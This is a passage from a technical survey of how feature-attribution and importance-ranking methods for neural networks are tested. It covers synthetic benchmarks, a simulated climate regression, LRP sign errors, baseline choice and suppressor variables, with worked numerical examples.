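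Comparing the two versions of the benchmark also suggests that training mattered more than the choice of score. The preprint used a penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than the published version did, and its gradient-based methods averaged 24% to 27% on the ring and 53% to 55% on XOR. In the published version, each of these methods gained 6 to 9 points on the ring, where the best and worst were only 4 points apart. Other details of the experiments may also have changed, so the penalty may not be the cause.

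Adding irrelevant features makes it harder for the two relevant ones to rank in the top two, because each must score higher than every irrelevant feature. Irrelevant features get their scores from stray weights in the network. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the largest of six is typically 1.3 standard deviations above their mean, and the largest of 2,046 is 3.4 above. A relevant feature with a modest score could therefore drop out of the top two even if the stray weights were no larger than before.

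The forests also show that the choice of score can matter. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for trees, scored 40.2% on XOR, compared with 54.5% for the usual importance score on the same forests. On the ring, the forests' predictions got worse as irrelevant features were added but their ranking stayed perfect, so poor prediction makes a poor ranking likely but doesn't always lead to one.

Passemiers and colleagues also tested eleven existing datasets, including MADELON, an artificial problem from a 2003 feature-selection contest with 20 relevant features. Since they did not know which 20 these were, they trained a random forest on each method's top 20 and scored its predictions on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. Features chosen by a random forest scored 0.965 and those chosen by LassoNet 0.950, while those chosen by the gradient-based methods scored between 0.61 and 0.65. So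 the gradient-based methods' weakness also appears on data the researchers did not design. On most of the other datasets, the methods scored nearly the same because many features were useful.

### Causes and indirect correlations

The causal-graph dataset tests whether a ranking puts the causes of the target above features that merely correlate with it. Two features can correlate without either causing the other if they share a cause. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn.

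On average, each gradient-based method ranked one of the seven causes (14.3%) among its top seven features. The random forest found 1.5 and TreeSHAP found two. LassoNet also found one, although its AUROC of 71.9% was not far below the forest's 75.4%. Here, unlike on the ring, a model could predict fairly well and still miss most of the causes.

We should partly expect this, because networks are trained to predict and a correlated feature can help with that. A perfect predictor might also ignore some causes. Suppose A influences the target only through B. A is a cause, but if the dataset also contains B, A adds no information. A ground truth that lists A then penalises a network for leaving out a feature it doesn't need.

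Most of the errors came from ranking irrelevant features too highly, as in the other datasets, rather than from indirect correlation. Passemiers and colleagues also scored the rankings against all 81 features related to the target, including those that are correlated with it but don't cause it. Only about 8 of the top 81 features in the gradient-based rankings were among these, and about 11 of the top 81 in TreeSHAP's.

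### Rankings that change with the starting weights

Retraining a network from different random weights may change its feature ranking if the ranking depends heavily on noise. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* tested this on a problem with ten features and 10,000 training examples. Feature 6 determines the label in 45% of examples, feature 1 in 35% and feature 2 in 20%, so the study's expected order is 6, 1, 2. Ten networks that differed only in their random seeds were all about 98% accurate. Saliency ranked the three relevant features highest in every run, but put feature 6 above feature 1 in only five of the ten.

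The data may not determine this order. When feature 6 determines the label, its value is around −10 and the label is almost certainly 1. When feature 1 determines the label, its value is around +10 and the label is almost certainly 0. A network can fit these examples with a steep or shallow slope, as long as its output is on the correct side. Saliency measures the slope, so it may have been correct for each network while the slopes varied with the starting weights. The expected order reflects how often each feature matters.

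The study's remedy is to train ten small networks that learn a weight for each feature, and then average their parameters into a single network. The individual networks sometimes ordered the features incorrectly, but the averaged network ordered them correctly in all ten repetitions. The method worked less well with deeper networks.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong. In a version of the switch dataset, one feature, the switch, decides which of two rules produces the label. Saliency ranked the same feature first and the switch second in all ten runs, although the study counts the switch as the most important feature. Integrated Gradients ranked the switch between sixth and ninth on the same networks. The study mentions taking absolute values only for saliency, so positive and negative values may have cancelled out and lowered the switch's Integrated Gradients score.

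Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, found much larger differences between runs on two standard image datasets. They trained each network five times from different starting weights and averaged the absolute gradients over test images. The scores were almost uncorrelated between runs, and were least stable for pixels that had low scores or were strongly correlated with other pixels. Averaging the scores over all rounds of training made them much more consistent on images of handwritten digits, but helped less on photographs.

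They then tested whether averaging also finds more relevant features, using simulated data with 1,000 examples and 500 features, 25 of them relevant. They decided how many features to select using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations with the other features but have no link of their own to the target. A feature was selected only if its score exceeded its knockoff's by enough to keep the expected share of false selections below a chosen limit, here 20%.

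The scores from the network with the lowest validation loss, the one usually kept, identified 52.7% of the relevant features. Averaging the scores of the 500 networks with the lowest losses raised this to 55.9%, and a different way of choosing 500 networks raised it to 60.0%. The best single setting reached 61.5%, but finding it required knowing which features were relevant. Validation loss was therefore an imperfect guide to which network would rank the features best.

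These results are modest for such a simple problem. The target is a weighted sum of the 25 relevant features, with coefficients between 10 and 30 in size. If its noise has a variance of one, like the other noise in the simulation, ordinary linear regression would estimate each coefficient to within about 0.05 and find all 25. Averaging reduced the random differences between networks but could not correct errors they shared.

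Knockoffs do not fix a badly trained network either. Passemiers and colleagues tested DeepPINK, a network that compares each feature with its knockoff during training, and it scored only 21.2% on the ring and 34.1% on XOR. They suggest averaging over networks trained on different samples, or repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked features and retraining. Removing features could help because it leaves the network less noise to fit, but a relevant feature removed early is never restored. They did not test either remedy in the published benchmark because of the computation required.

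Later work has often evaluated feature selection by predictive performance on real data. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on toy synthetic data and instead measures how well neural networks perform with the selected features. *SAND* (2025), which selects features by adding noise to the inputs during training, matched or beat other neural methods on standard datasets. Such tests are closer to how engineers use feature selection, but a method can do well on them by choosing correlated substitutes for the features that generated the target.

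## A simulated climate regression with a signed answer for every input

In most of the tests so far, the ground truth was only a list of relevant features, and there were often too few examples to tell whether errors came from the importance score or the network. For the benchmark in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes generated a million examples, and for each one they know how much every input raised or lowered the output.

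### How the data are made

Each example is a simulated map of sea-surface temperature that divides the oceans into 458 cells, each spanning 10 degrees of latitude and 10 of longitude. Every cell has a temperature anomaly, the difference from its normal temperature for the time of year. The researchers drew the anomalies from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and took the correlations between cells from monthly observations. Neighbouring cells therefore tend to be warm or cold together.

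The target stands for the climate of some region and is the sum of 458 functions, one per cell. Each function has six straight pieces that join at five break points. One break point is always at zero, where the function also equals zero. The other break points and the slopes are random, but neighbouring cells have similar slopes.

A cell's true contribution is the signed value of its own function. Every function is zero when its input is zero, so this value also equals the change from a zero baseline. The two standards therefore agree here, unlike in the earlier example sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). The four-term regression problem was also a sum of separate terms, but Wojtas and Chen graded only whether each method found the right features.

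The network had six hidden layers, narrowing from 512 units to 16, and was trained on 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the target. Linear regression explained 65%, so a large part of the target depends nonlinearly on the maps. The researchers published the maps, the outputs and the true contributions as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022).

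For each test map, they calculated the correlation between the 458 scores and the 458 true contributions. The correlation is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and signs, and −1 if the pattern is the same but every sign is reversed. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the correlation, so it measures signs and relative sizes but not absolute sizes.

### How the methods scored

Several of the tested methods are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. The z rule divides the share in proportion to each unit's contribution, positive or negative. Another common rule (α = 1, β = 0) counts only the positive contributions.

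| Method | How it scores a cell | Average correlation with the truth | Can it show both signs in one map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of the output | About 0 | Yes |
| Smoothed gradient | Average slope over noisy copies of the map | About 0 | Yes |
| Input × gradient | Slope times anomaly | About 0.8 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope from the baseline times the change from it | About 0.8 | Yes |
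| Occlusion | Fall in output when the cell is set to zero | About 0.8 | Yes |
| LRP, z rule | Backward division using all amounts | About 0.8 | Yes |
| LRP, positive-only rule | Backward division using positive amounts | Lower than the z rule | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | A related backward division | Similar to the positive-only rule | No |

Individual maps followed the same pattern. On one map with a positive output, the correlation was −0.08 for the gradient, −0.10 for the smoothed gradient and 0.82 for both the z rule and occlusion. The gradient had the wrong sign in both the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive, and the tropical Atlantic, where they were negative. On a map with a negative output, the two gradient methods had correlations of 0.03 and 0.07, while the four best methods had correlations between 0.8 and 0.85.

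### One cell worked by hand

A single curved function shows why the gradient did so badly. Suppose a cell's contribution is c(x) = x² and its anomaly is x = −1.

- The gradient is 2x = −2. If the cell warmed slightly, from −1 to −0.9, its contribution would fall from 1 to 0.81.
- The contribution from a zero baseline is (−1)² − 0² = +1. Being one unit colder than normal has raised the output by 1.
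- Input × gradient is (−1) × (−2) = +2. It has the right sign but is twice too large, because it applies the slope at −1 to the whole distance from zero.
- Integrated Gradients uses the average slope between 0 and −1, which is −1, and multiplies it by the change of −1 to get the correct +1.

The gradient of −2 is the correct slope, but the benchmark compares it with the input's contribution, which has the opposite sign. Smoothing does not help, because averaging the slope over noise symmetric around −1 still gives −2.

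Grading by correlation can miss errors in scale. If every cell's function were a multiple of x², input × gradient would double every contribution and still have a correlation of 1 with the true values.

Gradients can fail to match the contributions even when the function is linear. If a cell contributes βx, its gradient is β whether the cell is warm or cold, but its contribution changes sign with x. Flipping the sign of every anomaly in a map would therefore flip the sign of the correlation between the gradients and the contributions. A map and its sign-flipped version are equally likely under the data distribution, so the average correlation is zero even for a perfect linear network.

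Much of this failure comes from getting the sign of the contribution wrong. If β and x are independent standard normal variables, the absolute gradient and the absolute contribution have a correlation of 0.62, so saliency would partly indicate which cells contributed most in such a problem. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the gradient suitable for measuring sensitivity, which they distinguish from contribution, the quantity that their benchmark tests.

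### Why one form of LRP loses the sign

The positive-only rule multiplies each unit's share by fractions that are never negative. Every input's score is therefore either zero or has the same sign as the network's output.

The rule marked influential cells whether they raised or lowered the output. On the map with a positive output, it gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, where the true contributions were negative. Across the test maps, its scores matched the absolute contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, though on the positive-output map their correlation with the absolute contributions was only about 0.58.

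This can happen in a small network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(b), and output h₁ − 3h₂. For positive inputs the output equals a − 2b, so at a = 5 and b = 1 the output is 3, with a contributing 5 and b contributing −2.

| Step | z rule | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of h₁ | 6 | 3 |
| Share of h₂ | −3 | 0 |
| Score for a | 5 | 2.5 |
| Score for b | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.5 |

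b raises the output a little through h₁ and lowers it more through h₂. The positive-only rule discards the path through h₂, so b gets a positive score although its overall effect is negative. When a = 1 and b = 1, the output is −1 and both inputs get a score of −0.5, although a raises the output by 1.

A linear model has no hidden units in which a positive and a negative path can separate. Consistent with this, when the researchers applied the positive-only rule to a linear model in the benchmark, it highlighted only the inputs with positive contributions. They suggest that signs are more likely to mix as a model becomes more complex.

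Deep Taylor decomposition gave similar maps. It is defined only for positive outputs, so it returned nothing for the input with a negative output. The z rule does not have these problems, and in a ReLU network it is equivalent to input × gradient. With other units, such as sigmoid or SoftPlus, the two can give different results.

The same group also tested signs with a classification benchmark in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Each image contains circular and square outlines of random sizes, and a network classifies it by which shape covers more pixels. Every circle pixel is evidence for "circles" and against "squares", so a correct map usually needs both signs. The network classified more than 99% of test images correctly. The group again listed failure to distinguish signs as one of the main weaknesses of popular methods.

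### What the missing 0.2 measures

The best methods' average of 0.8, rather than 1, must be due to the network's imperfect fit to the target. On a sum of separate functions, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each cell exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), because each cell's slope depends on that cell alone. Occlusion gives the same answer, because setting one cell to zero removes only its own term. If the network had learned the target perfectly, both methods would have scored 1, apart from small numerical errors in the integral.

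The linear model's results support this reading. Input × gradient is exact for a linear model, up to its constant term, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the truth because the model approximated the target poorly. The neural network approximated the target much better, but its contributions were still far from perfect even when its predictions explained 99% of the variance.

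Input × gradient is not exact for the true function because the function's pieces have different slopes. A rough calculation from the published recipe gives it a correlation of about 0.7 with the truth for a perfect network. On the trained network, it exceeded that correlation and matched Integrated Gradients, which suggests the network smoothed over some of the bends in the true functions. The two methods give identical scores for any function that bends only at zero.

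Correlated inputs are a likely reason why such an accurate network could get contributions wrong. If two neighbouring cells nearly always have the same temperature, the network can shift some of one cell's effect to the other with little change in its predictions. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study, *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, by strengthening the correlations. They created datasets with nine levels of correlation and four sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, 360 in all.

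With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between input × gradient and the truth. The average rose at first, perhaps because more uniform maps made the target easier to learn. But the spread became much wider, especially at the sixth level, so some maps of scores were very accurate and others were poor. By the study's formula, two originally unrelated cells have a correlation of 0.94 at that level, far stronger than in the observed sea temperatures. With a million maps, the scores agreed closely with the truth at every level.

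To test whether the wider spread came from the scores or the networks, Krell and colleagues then changed some of the inputs and checked whether the output changed as much as the scores implied. The scores passed this test about equally well at all levels of correlation, so the researchers concluded that the networks had learned different functions. This evidence is indirect, because changing one cell while its neighbours stay the same produces maps unlike the training data. SHAP, which does not use gradients, gave very similar results to input × gradient, which also suggests that the spread came from the networks.

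The study suggests two remedies. One is to train several networks and compare their scores, since maps on which the networks agreed also tended to match the truth. The other is to score blocks of neighbouring cells instead of single cells. This made the results much less variable, since moving an effect from one cell to its neighbour does not change the total for a block that contains both.

### A target without interactions

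The additive design makes the true contributions easy to define, but it also makes the test easier for some methods. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all recover the exact contributions in an additive function, but they can disagree when inputs interact. In the earlier example f = ab, Integrated Gradients gave each input one half, but occlusion gives each input 1 because setting either to zero makes the output zero. The benchmark cannot show which of these answers is more useful. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that did best might be less effective where features interact.

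The Lorenz-63 study extends this kind of test to a system with interactions, since two of the system's three equations contain products of variables. Higgs and colleagues calculated separate references from the true derivatives, each using a score's own formula, so they did not have to choose one correct way to divide credit. They also used the input × gradient reference for LRP and the Integrated Gradients reference for SHAP.

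Each group of scores agreed best with its own reference. The correlations had absolute values of 0.86 to 0.99 for matched references, excluding the positive-only LRP rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched ones. The plain gradient, which had failed the climate benchmark, did best when the reference was the true derivative.

LRP's results again depended on the choice of rule. Input × gradient correlated at 0.95 with two LRP rules that keep negative evidence, but at only 0.68 with a version that used the positive-only rule in a single layer.

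This approach does not test whether a score's formula is a good definition of importance. Each reference uses the same formula as the score it is used to check, so a good match shows only that the network has learned the system's derivatives well.

### One prediction explained from four baselines

The climate benchmark fixes the baseline at zero, which represents normal temperatures everywhere. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff later showed in *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023) how much the choice of baseline can matter for a climate prediction.

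The researchers used 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. A small network took one simulation's temperature map for a year and estimated that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural variation between simulations. The network's average error was about 0.07°C. It estimated 15.4°C from one simulation's map of 2022, and the researchers explained this output using four baselines.

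| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of contributions | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

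Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Changing the baseline changed the pattern and signs of the contributions. For the same network and 2022 input map, the Himalayas had a strong positive contribution relative to 1850–1880 and a strong negative one relative to 2070–2100. Both signs are correct because the region was warmer in 2022 than in the earlier period and cooler than in the later one. A network with twelve hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results.

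An input can differ greatly from the baseline and still contribute little. The 2025 map contained a strong temperature pattern in the tropical Pacific, like those El Niño and La Niña produce, but the scores did not highlight it. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore this natural variation when estimating long-term warming. That is plausible, but it can't be checked because the true contributions are unknown for this problem.

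Like input × gradient, standard LRP has a built-in baseline of zero, which suits the benchmark because zero there means a normal temperature. The 2022 map is in degrees Celsius, so these methods could explain only why the network's output for it was 15.4°C instead of about 0°C. To explain the warming since 1850–1880 with them, a researcher would first have to subtract that period's average from every map and retrain or adjust the network to match.

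## Suppressor variables: large weights on inputs unrelated to the target

In the climate benchmark, correlated inputs let a network shift credit from one cell to its neighbour. Correlation can also lead a network to put a large weight on an input that carries no information about the target. Suppose the target is a signal z, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noise η is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The network receives two inputs:

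x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The second input is pure noise, independent of the target. The first contains the signal, but its sign matches the target only 63% of the time because the noise is so large. Subtracting one input from the other removes the noise completely:

f = x₁ − x₂ = z

This is the only linear model that makes no errors. Its input gradients are +1 and −1, so the two inputs have the same saliency, although only one of them is related to the target. At z = 1 and η = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and both input × gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give scores of 4 and −3.

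An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable. In the earlier tests, irrelevant features got their scores from stray weights, which better training can shrink. The weight of −1 on x₂, however, is part of the best solution, so more data and longer training only bring the network closer to that solution. Averaging the gradients over the dataset doesn't help either, because the gradients are the same for every example.

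The weight of −1 on x₂ means that the estimate of the signal falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays fixed. For example, if x₁ stays at 4 and x₂ rises from 3 to 4, all of x₁ must be noise, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0. In the data, however, when η rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The −1 therefore does not mean that high values of x₂ go with low values of the target.

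*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical medical example. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees a large importance score for sex may then wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

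### How large a suppressor's score can be

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a more general version, in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −c × s₁/s₂. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated.

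In one of their examples, c is −0.8 and the noise variances are 1 and 0.15. The weights are 0.44 for the informative input (they print 0.42) and 0.90 for the suppressor, so the suppressor looks twice as important. But this ranking depends on the inputs' units. If we standardise both inputs, the weights become 0.62 and 0.35. With only two inputs of this kind, a standardised suppressor can never outrank the informative input.

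With more inputs, a suppressor can outscore the informative inputs even after standardisation. Suppose ten inputs each contain the signal, the same shared noise and a little noise of their own, and an eleventh, the suppressor, contains only the shared noise. The best model averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so each of the ten has a weight of about 0.1 and the suppressor has a weight of about −1. If the shared noise again has a standard deviation of 3, the suppressor's standardised score is more than nine times that of any informative input.

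Many methods share this behaviour. For a linear model, LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the weights, and the common version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average. Wilming and colleagues give a formula for Integrated Gradients that contains squared inputs, which cannot be right for a function with a constant gradient. However, their conclusion that the suppressor generally gets a nonzero score still holds.

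The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the distribution of the data as well as the model. The simplest, the linear activation pattern, is the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the example with z and η, it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. To see why it works in general, let a list how strongly the signal appears in each input, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. The best weights are then:

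w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

The factor Σ⁻¹ mixes the inputs, so an input can have a nonzero weight even if its entry in a is zero. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs reverses the mixing and recovers a, up to a constant factor.

### A linear benchmark with 64 pixels

The 2022 study tested these ideas on simulated images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

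The label y is −1 or +1, and the pattern a determines where it appears in the image. The distractor ρ is a single random number for each image, which appears in the pattern d. The last part, η, is random noise correlated between pixels.

The signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and another, with the opposite sign, in the lower left. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right contains only the distractor, so it is unrelated to the label, but a model can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. The ground truth is the set of pixels where a is not zero, so importance anywhere in the right half of the image counts as an error.

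Wilming and colleagues scaled the signal, distractor and noise to the same overall size, then gave the signal a weight of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08. They split the remaining weight equally between the distractor and the noise, so even the strongest signal had less than a fifth of the distractor's weight. For each signal weight, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained logistic regression models on 800 images from each dataset. Accuracy on the other 200 rose from chance with no signal to nearly 100% at a weight of 0.08.

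They graded absolute scores in two ways. One grade was AUROC, the probability that a random signal pixel scores higher than a random pixel outside the signal. For the other, they set a threshold that at least 90% of non-signal pixels fall below, and measured the share of signal pixels among all pixels above it. This grade mostly ignores signal pixels with low scores, because a model may not need every signal pixel.

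| Methods | Result with the strongest signal |
|---|---|
| Linear activation pattern and FIRM, a related measure | Close to perfect |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, versions of the pattern approach for neural networks | Close to perfect |
| SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME and two measures that shuffle one feature at a time | AUROC of about 0.6 |

When Wilming and colleagues graded the neural-network methods on single images, the plain gradient came third, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution, but it still assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner. They describe the amounts in words and maps and give no percentages. LIME, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the shuffling measures assigned about as much importance to the upper right corner as to the upper left. LRP and the shuffling measures assigned much more importance to the upper right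 than to the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor.

Poor training did not cause these errors, since the models with the strongest signal were nearly perfect. The grading favoured the pattern methods, however, because the ground truth is the quantity that a linear activation pattern estimates. For a single image, the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched their averages over all images and barely resembled the image itself, so they describe the dataset well but explain little about why the model classified that image as it did.

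### Shapes on correlated backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) extended the benchmark to nonlinear problems. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contain T and L shapes like Tetris pieces. Each version of a problem has 40,000 images, including 2,000 for testing.

The test images have three kinds of background: independent noise in each pixel, the same noise smoothed over about ten pixels, and photographs. On the smoothed background, a pixel just outside a shape has almost the same noise as one just inside it. Subtracting the outer pixel from the inner one cancels most of that noise and reveals the shape, so the outer pixel acts as a suppressor.

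| Problem | What determines the class | Accuracy on smoothed backgrounds, fully connected and convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T added at the top left, or an L added at the bottom right | 100.0% and 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplying the background | 89.2% and 98.5% |
| Moving object | A T or an L at a random place and rotation | 99.5% and 100.0% |
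| XOR | Both shapes are present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign | 100.0% and 100.0% |

They also trained a linear model, which can solve only the linear problem. On the smoothed background it reached 100% accuracy, even though the shape had a weight of only 0.02 in the image and the background had 0.98. With independent noise and the same weights, the best possible classifier would be right about 82% of the time. On the smoothed background, a classifier that compared only the average brightness of the two shape areas would be right about 53% of the time, by a rough calculation. The models must therefore have cancelled noise by comparing nearby pixels.

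Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods, including saliency, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and several forms of SHAP, and graded the absolute scores with three measures:

- **Precision** is the share of shape pixels among the top-ranked pixels.
- **Importance mass accuracy** is the share of all importance that falls on shape pixels.
- **Earth mover's distance** measures how far the importance would have to move to cover the shape evenly. They rescale it so that 1 is perfect.

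The third measure is hard to interpret because a map of random numbers already scores about 0.7 on the moving-object problem and 0.875 on the others. Importance mass accuracy has a wider range, and in many settings it was 0.5 or less for every method, so at least half of the importance fell outside the shapes.

The best results came from the convolutional network on the moving-object problem. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, averaged above 0.8 with independent noise. LRP averaged above 0.8 with independent noise and with photographs. A uniform map would score only a few percent, since the shape covers 64 of the 4,096 pixels before its edges are smoothed. But the networks needed a strong signal to solve this problem, so the shapes stood out clearly from the background.

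Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, and the largest drop in importance mass accuracy was on the moving-object problem. Many maps had halos of importance just outside the shapes, as we would expect if the networks used those pixels to cancel noise. However, fainter shapes could also account for part of the drop. Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal strength for each background so that the networks could learn the task, which lowered the shape's weight from 0.575 to 0.375 on the moving-object problem and from 0.64 to 0.04 on the multiplicative one.

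PatternNet and PatternAttribution lost much of their advantage outside the linear problem. They did well on XOR, where both shapes always appear in the same places, but worse on the moving-object problem. They tend to reproduce a fixed pattern from the training data, which cannot match a shape that moves.

### Why an edge detector did so well

Clark and colleagues also scored maps made without using the network. One came from a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that measures the curvature of brightness around each pixel. On smoothed backgrounds, it scored better than nearly all the importance methods on the moving-object and XOR problems.

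This filter can find the shape without any information about the classes, because brightness changes over about 1.5 pixels at the shape's edges and over about ten pixels in the background. If the shape is as bright as a typical fluctuation in the background, brightness changes roughly seven times as steeply at its edges.

An edge map is the same for every network, including an untrained one, so its high score is not evidence of what a network learned. A map can do well on this benchmark just by locating the visible object. The result is still poor for the importance methods, whose maps put more weight on the background. They did better on precision, where most of them beat the simple comparison maps in most settings, according to an earlier version, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023).

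### Watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs

Edges also complicate the suppressor explanation, because a background pixel may score highly simply because it is bright or sharp. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three training sets:

- In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a clue to the class.
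- In the balanced set, it appeared on half of the images of each class. It carried no information about the class, but a network could benefit from recognising it and removing it from the picture.
- The last set had no watermarks.

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 92% on new confounded images but 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 89% on both kinds of images.

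The researchers then applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two forms of LRP and deconvolution to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it for all three kinds of network.

For Integrated Gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2%. Across all five methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation, and the type of training images explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training and so cannot have learned to use it as a suppressor.

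A high score in those networks is not necessarily an error. Their AUROC fell from 90% on clean images to 87% when half of the images had watermarks, so the watermark did affect their outputs. It is harder to defend the confounded and balanced networks having almost the same scores, because the confounded networks depended heavily on the watermark and the balanced ones hardly at all.

The baseline may be part of the explanation. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. We would expect this from methods that multiply a gradient by an input's distance from zero, because the watermark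 brightens the image, which moves pixels away from zero in the usual encoding and towards it in the inverted one. The study did not include the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by this distance.

### Association with the target or use by the network

Whether a suppressor's score is wrong depends on what importance should mean. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an important feature must be statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. By this standard, any nonzero score for x₂ is a false positive. The property still allows a feature that is associated with the target to score zero if the network ignores it.

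Their argument is based on how people use the scores. A scientist looking for a drug target would waste time on a suppressor, because changing it cannot affect the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may suspect discrimination, but the model might be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. In the example with z and η, the output is independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a large weight. Haufe and colleagues say that such cases raise the question of what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

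The opposing view is that a score should describe the network. Without x₂, the network's accuracy falls from 100% to 63%, and a score of zero would hide this dependence.

The axioms behind Integrated Gradients reflect this second view. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The input (0, 3) and the baseline (0, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are −3 and 0, so x₂ must get a nonzero score. But the statistical association property requires x₂ to get a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both requirements on this network.

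Deletion tests can't settle whether x₂ is important either, because they already assume that an input is important if the model uses it. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and shuffling its values between examples raises the error to 18. A method that gives x₂ a high score therefore passes. Haufe and colleagues object that these tests break the link between the inputs. Shuffling pairs the noise in x₁ with unrelated noise in x₂, which never happens in the original data.

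Each definition answers different practical questions:

| Question about x₂ | Answer | Relevant definition |
|---|---|---|
| Can we stop collecting it? | No, accuracy would fall to 63%. | Use by the network |
| What if its sensor starts returning unrelated noise of the same size? | Accuracy would fall to 59%, worse than without x₂. | Use by the network |
| Can it indicate the target by itself? | No. | Association with the target |
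| Is it worth studying as a possible cause of the target? | No. | Association, which can rule out most candidates but cannot prove a cause |

Haufe's group accepts much of this division. In the 2022 paper, they say that finding the inputs that strongly influence a model can help with debugging, and in the later one, that developers may want to know which features a model uses so that they can remove the rest. They object mainly to treating such scores as information about the target. That objection holds for the linear examples, where the mathematics is exact.

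Applied to one feature at a time, the association requirement would make both XOR inputs unimportant. In the XOR images of *XAI-TRIS*, each shape is positive in half of the images of each class, so no single pixel is related to the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shape pixels as important, because they also accept features that are associated with the target "by construction". For single pixels, this ground truth is not equivalent to the statistical definition, although they describe it as equivalent.

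In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, suppressors and XOR inputs are both marginally null but not conditionally null, so testing features one at a time cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the data were generated, which is known for synthetic data but often not for real data.

Scores based on association can also be high for features that the network does not use. Suppose we add a third input, x₃, equal to z plus separate noise. This input is unnecessary and its weight is zero, but its covariance with the output is 1, the same as for x₁. The input gradient correctly shows that the network does not use x₃.

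Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are both associated with the target and important to the model. In this example, the gradient selects x₁ and x₂, association selects x₁ and x₃, and only x₁ passes both tests. On XOR data, however, no feature would pass both.

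## Networks built by hand so that their reasoning is known

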